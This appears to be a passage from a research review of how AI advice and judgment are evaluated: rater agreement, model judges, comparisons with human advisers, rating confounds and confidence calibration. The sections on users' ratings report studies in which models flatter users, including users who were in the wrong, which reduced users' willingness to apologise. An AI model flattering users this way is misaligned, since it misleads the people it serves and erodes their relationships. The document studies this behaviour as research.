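When researchers cannot check a panel's verdicts against the truth, they usually report rater agreement, which is how closely independent raters score the same answers. The plain percentage of matching verdicts is misleading, because raters also match by luck. If two raters each approve 80% of answers, they would agree on 68% of them by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If these raters actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to panels of any size. For numerical scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance.

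Experienced people often disagree about quality. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), tournament forecasters rated the reasons others gave for their predictions. Across 850 pairs of raters who had each judged at least 100 of the same explanations, the average kappa was 0.24 on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to good or not good, the raters agreed on 68.6% of the explanations, but kappa fell to 0.12 because chance alone would have produced most of that agreement.

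Raters can agree because they share a bias. If three raters all dislike blunt advice, they will all mark down the practical answer, and their agreement will be high. Raters who all read the cases in the same order may also share an order effect. Researchers can also raise agreement through their choice of raters. Wachsmuth and colleagues built a well-known collection of 320 debate posts, which three experts scored on 15 dimensions of quality. According to *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), they chose these three from a pool of seven because the three had agreed in a pilot. This makes sense if the other four had misunderstood the task, but the three may also have agreed because they had similar tastes. Even so, *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) reports alphas of only 0.26 for emotional appeal and 0.51 for overall quality.

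Low agreement can mean that raters hold different values. One rater may come from a family in which children nurse their parents at home, while another thinks the father's earlier wish should bind his daughter. Both could read the two answers carefully and still prefer different ones, and training them to agree would only suppress one view. But raters can also disagree because one of them misreads a text or because they apply different standards. In *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, one expert missed the irony in a post and called the post very weak, while another found the irony highly effective. Some experts marked arguments down because they thought the topic unworthy, while others marked such arguments up because they thought it was harder to argue well about an unworthy topic.

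A researcher can distinguish noisy ratings from differences in standards by asking raters to score the same answers again some weeks later. If a rater contradicts herself, her scores are noisy. If two raters each repeat their earlier scores but disagree with each other, they are probably applying different standards, and the researcher should report the split instead of averaging their scores.

### Language models as judges

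Language models used as judges are cheap and can rate thousands of answers in a day. In *Shadows of wisdom*, Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024) tested them on 347 Canadian and American adults' accounts of workplace conflicts. Models including GPT-4 marked whether each account showed qualities such as intellectual humility, perspective-taking and a search for compromise. They agreed with expert human coders on more than 80% of the classifications, and the median kappa for the best models was 0.80. Agreement was somewhat lower on intellectual humility.

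This kappa is much higher than the forecasters' 0.24, probably because the question was narrower. It is easier to tell whether someone looks for a compromise than how good her reasoning is. The models were also coding people's accounts of their own conflicts, so the result may not carry over to advice that chatbots write. A model that matches the coders perfectly also repeats any mistakes they share.

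Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, investigated why model judges disagree about which of two answers is better. They gave 21 models 50,013 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. Among the 19 models not heavily influenced by the order of the answers, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although all 19 found the same plan more specific.

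Cao and colleagues explain the disagreement by how much weight each judge gives to each attribute. They fitted a formula that uses a weighted sum of a judge's attribute verdicts to predict the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. The weights differed between judges but stayed much the same when fitted to different halves of one judge's data. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Two judges might agree that the consoling answer in the caregiving case is warmer and the practical one more specific, but the judge that gives warmth more weight would choose the consoling answer.

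Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 cases that had divided the models. They agreed on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons but on only 57.6% of the overall verdicts. Cao and colleagues picked these cases by hand and asked about only two or three attributes in each, so 92.8% may be too high for answers in general. Among the models, agreement was weaker on some attributes that matter a lot for advice. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the quality of the strategy 68.4% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Some disputes between judges are therefore about what is true or workable.

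Fitting new weights to a set of reference verdicts raised the judges' average agreement with those verdicts from 66.48% to 71.97%. Once someone has chosen a standard, a developer can therefore move a model judge towards it fairly easily.

Model judges sometimes agree with experts better than the experts agree with one another. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), credentialed experts in fields such as cardiology and immunology checked whether answers stated particular claims. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.53, below the minimum the researchers had set in advance, and it ranged from 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, where there were few claims to compare. Kappa averaged 0.48 between two experts but 0.59 between an expert and the model judge Sonnet 5. The researchers don't conclude that the model is the better judge. A judge who always takes the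 middle position will agree well with a divided panel without knowing more than any of its members. For example, if two experts score an answer 3 and 7 and a model gives it 5, the model is two points from each of them while they are four points apart.

Some researchers try to avoid judges by measuring how closely a model's text resembles an expert's. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, collected 196 dilemmas, mostly from research ethics, together with expert opinions. They scored four models on 51 of them using a combination of four text-similarity measures. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, with 0.45, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest, with 0.41. An answer would lose points for reaching a different but equally sound solution. If the expert had advised the woman to start with paid help, the practical answer would score badly. The scores also still depend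 on the taste of a few researchers, because Du and colleagues chose the measures by ranking ten model answers themselves and keeping the measures that came closest to their ranking.

### Philosophical arguments that nobody can check

The hardest answers to grade are those on questions that no fact will ever settle. A researcher can make advice about care worse by putting in a wrong sum, but she has no such check for a claim about free will. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, propose grading the arguments instead of the conclusions. People who will never agree about utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being, may still agree about a particular objection to it. For instance, an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant if the position text limits the theory to finite cases.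 Cooper and colleagues collected short position texts and critiques of them, and had experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on how central the disputed point is, how successfully the critique attacks it, correctness, clarity and overall quality.

One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what she believes. Another critique is that the moral claim is in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the first critique 0.9.

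Cooper and colleagues tested how closely they agreed with each other on 52 critiques. Four raters scored all of them independently, and two others scored some. The raters then met for seven to eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a combined measure of distance that runs from 0 to 1, their first scores were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the final average, and their last scores were between 0.058 and 0.069 from it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away. Cooper's scores moved much closer to the final average when she double-checked them before the discussion, so haste caused part of the original disagreement.

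Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views of how much detail a critique needs. Three remained after the meetings: one about the meaning of a text, one about the force of a thought experiment, and one about whether an author had already allowed for the objection. In another case, raters with opposite views of the conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was, which supports the idea of grading arguments. But the raters were working on the same project, and Cooper and colleagues concede that a different group might have given different results. The final average also includes each rater's own scores, so the raters look somewhat closer to it than they would to an outsider's verdict.

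Untrained model judges make errors that show the need for expert ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested the model Qwen 3.6-27B on critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The model gave 0.9 or more to 29% of those written by models, but to only 10% of those written by people. Fluent or confident style may have misled it, although the dataset's selection process also favoured model-written critiques that fool model judges. After training on a few hundred of the expert-rated critiques, it gave none of the low-rated ones such a high score, and it kept most of its improvement when the researchers reworded the critiques. In *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), Takeshita and Matsuda built a system that writes commentaries on philosophy papers. Language models judged the commentaries coherent and well structured, but without expert ratings that is weak evidence that the arguments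 are good.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions by August 2026. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes the results, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85. The best models scored well below that, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to approach it in about a year. Beyond that point the benchmark will reveal little, because a model that noticed a flaw all the experts had missed would lose points for it.

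Raters could use the same method on advice. A panel split over whether the woman should resign could still agree that "you can't get back time with a parent" is a weak reason to resign when she may be able to take leave. But Cooper and colleagues found that some critiques simply reject a contested view, such as that God exists, and that raters can't score these without taking a side. Raters of advice will often have the same problem, because many answers to a question like the woman's depend on a contested view of how much children owe their parents.

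## What raters reward when they score AI advice

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly asked people to rate advice from a language model alongside advice from a human writer, usually without telling them which is which. Raters have mostly scored the model's advice as high as the human's or higher. But they may score an answer highly because it is long, warm or fluent, or because they agree with it, and all of this can be true of bad advice. The ratings are evidence of good judgment only where researchers have ruled out these other explanations.

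### Models against columnists and an ethicist

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 questions from ten advice columns with the columnists' own. Each of 404 people read one question with both answers, and they rated ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. ChatGPT's answers were also about twice as long, so the researchers ran a second survey in which it kept to roughly the columnist's length, and its advice was still rated higher.

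*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4 with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" in the New York Times. GPT-4 answered 20 dilemmas from the column that were too recent for it to have seen. Online participants, business students, and a panel of experts that included academics and clergy rated how useful each piece of advice would be to the person who had asked, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Scientific American, the ratings for Appiah and the model did not differ significantly. The experts' average rating was 4.94, which is fairly useful but not outstanding. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that online participants preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time.

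Terwiesch and Meincke suspect that training made GPT-4 agreeable and that its training data probably included Appiah's earlier columns. Terwiesch told Penn Today that Appiah attributes the result to the model's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it learned through its broad training. If so, most raters would like its advice because it is close to what they already think. The comparison is also a little unfair to Appiah, who has to interest a newspaper's readers as well as help the person who wrote to him.

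Dillion and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Americans rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the experiment used 900 participants and 50 dilemmas and found no difference on nuance, arguably the rated quality closest to wise judgment.

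Raters have preferred models by a wider margin when the human writers were less skilled. In a 2024 study by Aharoni and colleagues, summarized in Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, 299 American adults rated explanations of why an act was wrong or acceptable. They rated GPT-4's above the human ones on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and intelligence. The human explanations came from undergraduates, and there were only ten pairs. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style. GPT-4's prose is more polished than most undergraduates' but hardly more polished than Appiah's, which may be why its lead nearly vanished against him.

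### Reddit commenters against GPT-4o and GPT-5

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from language models with human advice that Reddit users had voted for. The researchers took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. They compared four answers to each post: the human comment with the most votes, a human comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and one answer each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They had told both models to write succinctly, like a typical Reddit commenter.

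The raters were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, including teachers, coaches, counsellors, personal trainers and human resources staff. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they may not technically be. Each rater judged the answers to two posts without knowing who had written them. They scored every answer from 1 to 7 on six statements, including that it was likely to be effective, was tailored to the recipient, and seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on objective guidance. The last of these measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm or please the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. The raters then ranked the four answers twice, first on which was best overall and then on which would help most if the person followed it for several months.

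Raters scored and ranked both models above both human comments, and the models' lead grew when raters thought about the long term. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did a little better. The rankings did not reliably separate the two models, so the study is weak evidence that GPT-5 gives worse advice than GPT-4o. It is better evidence that GPT-5's higher scores on general benchmarks did not lead to higher ratings for its advice.

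GPT-4o may have seen some of the posts in training, so three of the researchers repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025.

| Average score, 1 to 7 | Top Reddit comment | GPT-4o | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and thorough | 4.62 | 6.35 | 1.73 |
| Would seek advice again | 4.67 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Pleasing more than objective | 3.45 | 5.03 | 1.58 |
| Supportive and respectful | 5.03 | 6.57 | 1.54 |
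| Likely to be effective | 4.73 | 5.98 | 1.25 |
| Tailored to the recipient | 5.00 | 5.92 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o's lead was largest for clarity and thoroughness and smallest for fitting the advice to the person, as one would expect from well-organized general advice. The raters preferred GPT-4o even though they thought it was trying harder to please, so recognizing flattery does not necessarily stop raters from rewarding it. There were only three raters, all of them researchers on the study, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

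One post came from a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends, whose one good habit was exercise. The top comment suggested in one sentence that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-4o gave him encouragement and five numbered steps, the second of which mentioned personal training. A rater who values thoroughness would choose GPT-4o's answer, which includes the commenter's idea, but a man who feels overwhelmed might act on one suggestion and ignore a list of five. Nobody in the study followed any of the advice, so even the long-term ranking is a prediction by raters who spent a median of about 21 minutes on the whole task.

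### Ratings from the person who asked

Kumar's raters judged advice given to strangers. Most ratings of chatbots in daily use come from the person who asked the question, who has more reason to enjoy being told they are right.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirm what users have done or plan to do. Another model classified each answer. The measure is the share of answers that explicitly approve, out of all those that explicitly approve or disapprove. The researchers used three collections of text:

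- On 3,027 requests for advice, people approved in 39% of their answers, and the models' average was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on who is to blame for a conflict, the models approved in 51% of cases. The human figure was 0%, because the researchers had chosen only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved in 47% of cases.

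The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be the average of these three numbers, which would make it a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, this would mean that people affirmed users 39% of the time and models about 87%, whereas "49% more often" would ordinarily suggest 39% and 58%.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns. Some chatted with a model that approved about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others with a model that disapproved.

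In the three experiments, participants who received approval became more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They also became less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

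Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again, even though these replies left them less willing to make amends. Many called the approving model "objective", "fair" or "honest". A larger sample would not average this mistake out, because it shifts the ratings in one direction.

Reluctance to make amends can be a good or bad result, depending on who was at fault. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, so approval was a mistake, at least by the forum's standards. Nobody had judged the 800 real conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and for them the approving model gave the better verdict. The experiments also compared approval only with disapproval, not with neutral advice, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies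 as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model talking people into apologies they didn't owe.

A classifier that counts sycophancy by looking for explicit approval would probably miss the consoling answer in the caregiving case, because that answer never tells the woman to resign. But it tells her to listen to what her heart "has already decided" and promises her peace, so she can read it as permission for whichever choice she was leaning towards. If she wants to resign, the practical answer disagrees with her, and she would probably rate it lower for that.

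### Agreeing with the verdict or with the reasons

Advice can agree with someone by recommending what she wants to do or by appealing to what she cares about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In the study, 121 British and American participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. The researchers assumed that in each dilemma a participant would favour the option that served whichever of the two values she had scored higher.

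Three artificial advisers replied to every dilemma. For example, a participant who values family above achievement might ask whether to take a promotion that would leave less time for her children. The first adviser recommends turning it down because being present is how she cares for them. The second also recommends turning it down, but to stay free for a bigger offer later. The third recommends taking it because the extra money is how she will care for her children in the long run. The first adviser matches her values in both verdict and reasons, the second only in verdict, and the third only in reasons.

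Participants chose the third kind of adviser in 40% of cases, the first in 31% and the second in 29%. If people simply rewarded agreement, they should have chosen the first most often. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative, as long as it starts from what they care about.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that people prefer approval. One difference is that Park's participants were considering a choice nobody had made yet, while Cheng's were hearing whether they had behaved badly. People may welcome a different plan more readily than criticism of what they have done.

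Another explanation is that the third adviser subtly flattered participants. Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do. Someone who puts family first on a questionnaire might still want the promotion, and the third adviser would then give her the verdict she wants along with a reason she can be proud of. As this explanation predicts, the preference for this adviser was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against self-interest. Asking participants for their own verdict before they read the advice would help to test this explanation.

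The preference also depended on how participants would use the adviser. When they considered using the same advisers on new tasks, their choices shifted towards the one that matched both verdict and reasons. The share who wanted no adviser was 12% for consultation and 38% for acting on their behalf. A high rating for advice is therefore poor evidence that people would trust the adviser to carry it out.

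A woman who puts family first would probably rate the practical answer higher if it appealed to that value, even if its plan stayed the same. Its reasons are now mostly about money and timing, but it could open with "Keep your job for now, because with an income you can look after him for longer." Some of the higher rating would be deserved, because the Berlin criteria for wisdom give credit for reasoning from the values of the person who has the problem, and people are more likely to consider advice that addresses their own concerns. It would be a rating error if an appeal to the same value, such as "Resign now, because he needs you," also made a bad plan more attractive.

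### Length, tone and guesses about the author

The studies control for different confounds, features that can raise a rating whether or not the advice is sound. Nobody has had the two answers in the caregiving case rated, so the last column is a prediction about them.

| Confound | Which study isolates it | Likely effect on the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Howe and colleagues matched the model's length to the columnist's | Slightly favours the practical answer, which has 117 words to the consoling one's 90 |
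| Warmth | Cheng and colleagues gave the same verdict in a warm or a neutral tone | Favours the consoling answer, perhaps by little |
| Fluency | None of these studies | Favours the consoling answer, which has no sums to interrupt it |
| Agreement with the verdict | Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval | Favours the consoling answer if the rater would resign, and the practical one if she wouldn't |
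| Agreement with the reasons | Park and colleagues varied reasons and verdict separately | Favours the consoling answer among raters who put family first |
| Guesses about the author | Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as human or AI | Favours whichever answer the rater takes for a person's |

Kumar and colleagues chose not to control for length, although it is the easiest confound to remove. In a second experiment, 49 raters compared edited versions of answers to 25 of the posts. The top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's answers averaged 191. GPT-5 produced two edited versions of each comment. In the first, it made only the changes that raters in the first experiment had asked for, and the average length was 120 words. In the second, it added whatever it found the comment lacked. GPT-5 was told to match the original length, but these versions averaged 317 words.

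When raters chose the best answer overall, the long versions of the human comments came first, ahead of both edited versions of GPT-4o's answers, and the short versions came last. Raters may have been rewarding length, but the long versions also included things a reader may be right to value, such as a small first step and a way to recover from a bad week. When raters considered long-term benefit, edited GPT-4o answers took the first two places, so a developer could get a different winner by changing the question.

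A cleaner test is to pad the consoling answer with 100 words about how hard it is to see a parent grow frail, without adding any advice. If its score rose, the raters would be rewarding length itself. A researcher who can't rewrite the answers can estimate statistically how much each extra word adds to a score and subtract that effect. This correction can go too far, because it would also take points from the practical answer for its sentence about unpaid leave, which is the most useful thing either answer tells the woman.

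Warmth seems to matter less than approval. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, half of the replies had a friendly, human-like tone and half had a neutral one. Tone did not significantly affect how good participants thought the replies were, whether they would come back, or how far the replies changed their minds. Approval clearly affected all three. If this carries over to the caregiving case, the consoling answer would gain more from endorsing whatever the woman has decided than from telling her to be gentle with herself. The result also means that developers can't remove the harm of flattery by making a model sound colder, and that a model can be kind without flattering anyone.

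That experiment varied the tone of replies written by a model. It doesn't show whether raters reward fluency, or smooth, readable prose, because all of the replies were probably fluent. Fluency is more likely to confound the comparisons with undergraduates and Reddit commenters, and neither comparison separates it from the quality of the advice. Researchers could have an editor polish the human answers without changing their content, or ask a model to rewrite both answers in the same plain style. They would then need to check that the edits hadn't added or removed any advice.

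Raters sometimes guess who wrote an answer, even when researchers hide the source. In the study by Howe and colleagues, they did no better than chance at identifying ChatGPT. Aharoni's raters did better than chance, as did Kumar's. Kumar's raters marked the models' answers as AI-written far more often than the human comments, although they also suspected about one in five human comments of being AI-written. They still ranked the models' answers higher.

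A rater's guess about whether a person or an AI wrote a reply can change the score substantially. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that an identical reply came from an AI. On a seven-point scale, the human label raised ratings of quality by 0.64 points and of moral trust, which is belief in the adviser's integrity, by 1.09. Replies that took the participant's side were rated 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality across the three experiments, so the label affected quality ratings about as much as approval did. The label made no difference to how much the reply changed participants' minds, even though they trusted the adviser less when told it was an AI.

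A blind comparison is fair to the model, but it doesn't show how people will receive the advice in real life, where they know it comes from a chatbot. Most participants in Howe's study would have preferred a human to answer their own questions. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) likewise reports that most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but that their attitudes improve once they see how good it can be. A researcher who cares about real use could tell half the raters whether a person or a chatbot wrote each answer, then compare their scores with the other half's.

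The same approach works for tone. A researcher could write each caregiving answer in two styles and give every rater one of the four versions. The practical answer could begin by acknowledging how much the woman has had to handle in five weeks and then give the same plan. The consoling answer, in a plain style, would say roughly: "There is no correct answer. You can rebuild a career but not time with a parent. Do what you already want to do." The advice is the same, but the plain style makes it much easier to see that it overlooks the shortage of jobs like hers and leaves her to decide without help. If raters liked the original and disliked this version, most of the original's score came from its style. If they liked both, the researcher would have to consider whether they agreed with the maxim about careers and parents or had failed to notice that it is false in her case.

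## Whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Unlike ratings of advice, which depend partly on what raters like, calibration is measured only against what turns out to be true.

### How researchers score calibration

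One common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 70–79% and 80–89%. For each bin they calculate the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.15.

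The ECE depends on the choice of bins, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Suppose a model makes half of its claims at 60% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and makes the other half at 90% confidence and is right on 70%. If one bin covers everything above 50%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, and the ECE is 0. If the two groups fall into separate bins, the ECE is 0.20.

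The Brier score, computed without bins, is the average squared difference between each claim's stated probability and its outcome (1 if the claim came true, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely gets the best expected score by saying 80%.

Suppose a model forecasts whether each of many stroke patients will manage on three hours of help a day after six months, and half of them do. If it always gives 50%, it is perfectly calibrated. Every forecast misses by 0.5, so its Brier score is 0.5², or 0.25. If it instead gives 80% for half of the patients and 20% for the rest, and the outcome it rates more likely happens 80% of the time, it is still perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.16. If it gives 95% or 5% with the same hit rate, its score is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or 0.1825.

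Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, credits Murphy (1973) with splitting the Brier score into three parts. The score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration:

- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends on the patients and not on the forecaster.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between the results in each group of forecasts and the base rate. Patients in the 80% group do better than the base rate by 0.3 and those in the 20% group do worse by 0.3, which gives 0.09.
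- Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the results. For the model that says 95% and is right 80% of the time, it is 0.15², or 0.0225.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80% or 20%, right 80% of the time | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% or 5%, right 80% of the time | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.15 |

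The model that always says 50% has a better ECE than the overconfident model but a worse Brier score. A family deciding how much care to arrange would learn nothing from its predictions, while the overconfident model's predictions would be useful, though exaggerated.

### Ways of getting a confidence from a model

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that the county must keep the woman's job open during her leave. She can ask it to state a number. She can also look at token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token, so if it has to answer yes or no, the probability of "yes" can serve as its confidence. Or she can ask the same question 20 times, with the random variation that chatbots normally use, and count the answers. If 14 are yes, the confidence is 70%.

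These methods can give different results because they measure different things. When a model states its confidence as a number, that number is generated text like the rest of its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper that argues for a rival kind of model, holds that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with measurements of models' internal activity. One pattern of activity indicates fairly accurately whether an answer is right, and another determines the confidence the model states, but the two are almost unrelated.

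In one study described in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), more than 75% of the confidence scores that models stated on a 0–100 scale fell on just three values. Asking for a number from 0 to 20 instead made the scores more informative.

Token probabilities estimate how likely a word is to come next, which isn't quite the same as how likely a claim is to be true. A model may divide its probability between "yes" and "probably" even though they mean much the same. Preference training can distort these probabilities, according to research that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite, and companies often don't let outsiders see them. Agreement across repeated samples measures consistency, so a model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it 20 times out of 20.

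Researchers can combine methods. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of computer tasks, had each model estimate its chance of success five times before attempting a task and averaged the estimates. The average doesn't measure how confident the model would be after trying, so a calibration score applies only to a particular way and time of asking.

### Calibration in models from 2025 and 2026

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released between 2024 and mid-2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on hard material, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easier science questions. People show the same pattern. This pattern can arise when confidence only loosely follows difficulty, which makes it too high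 on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess when a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and how likely that guess was to be right to within a certain number of years. They compared the answers with official life tables. When the guess had to be right to within a year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average ECE of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for chat models.

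ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

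They conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Their figures hardly support this, because the two leaders tied to three decimal places and the Brier score also rewards resolution, which is how well forecasts separate outcomes that happen from those that don't. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four kinds of question.

Later models are not reliably better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions from documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident but right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

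The gap was much wider when the Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted its own success in research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had it list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. They kept 87 after an audit. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

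Grouping the problems by the model's confidence splits this score into three parts. Uncertainty contributes about 0.093, which is low because success was rare. Resolution subtracts only about 0.010, and miscalibration adds about 0.267. The model's confidence was still somewhat useful for choosing problems. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. It might have been less overconfident about problems someone else chose, because choosing its own favoured those it had overrated.

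One model's calibration can also vary between tasks. Oliveira gave eight models five short tasks and scored how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on 24 questions with numerical answers, 88 out of 100, but the lowest on 12 factual questions, 41. It claimed 100% confidence on eleven of the factual questions and 95% on the other, but the automatic marking accepted only eight of its answers. A company that passed answers to a human whenever confidence fell below 80% would have passed on none of the 12, including the four that the marking rejected.

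Part of that low score comes from a penalty for giving nearly the same confidence every time. Without the penalty, Flash would have scored 60, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88. One of Flash's four "errors" was a correct answer that the marking program rejected because it included a Nobel laureate's middle initial. Twelve questions are too few to establish much. Oliveira calls the whole test exploratory because human answers met the required level of agreement on only one of the five tasks and missed a second requirement on all of them.

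### Whether models act on what they know about themselves

A chatbot that is often wrong about employment rules should send a user who asks about them to her personnel office. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether models make this kind of decision, using about 250,000 evaluations of 16 models from 2024 and 2025. It looked at five kinds of behaviour instead of relying on the confidence numbers models stated. Models could bet points on an answer, skip a question for a guaranteed point, choose between an easy and a hard question, pass a question to a tool or a human reviewer, or hedge in an ordinary reply.

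When Wang converted the bets into probabilities, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.083 to 0.526 and the average Brier score was 0.315. These figures probably overstate how badly calibrated the models are. Models won or lost the number of points they bet, from one to ten, so the best bet on any answer more likely right than wrong was ten. At 60% confidence, a bet of ten gains two points on average and a bet of six gains 1.2. A model that bet to maximize its expected score would therefore look overconfident. Wang concedes that the betting rule does not strictly reward reporting confidence honestly.

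Models were also overconfident on tasks that combined two subjects. On 112 such tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but each got fewer than 54% right. This matters for advice on the woman's question, which combines medicine, employment rules and a household budget.
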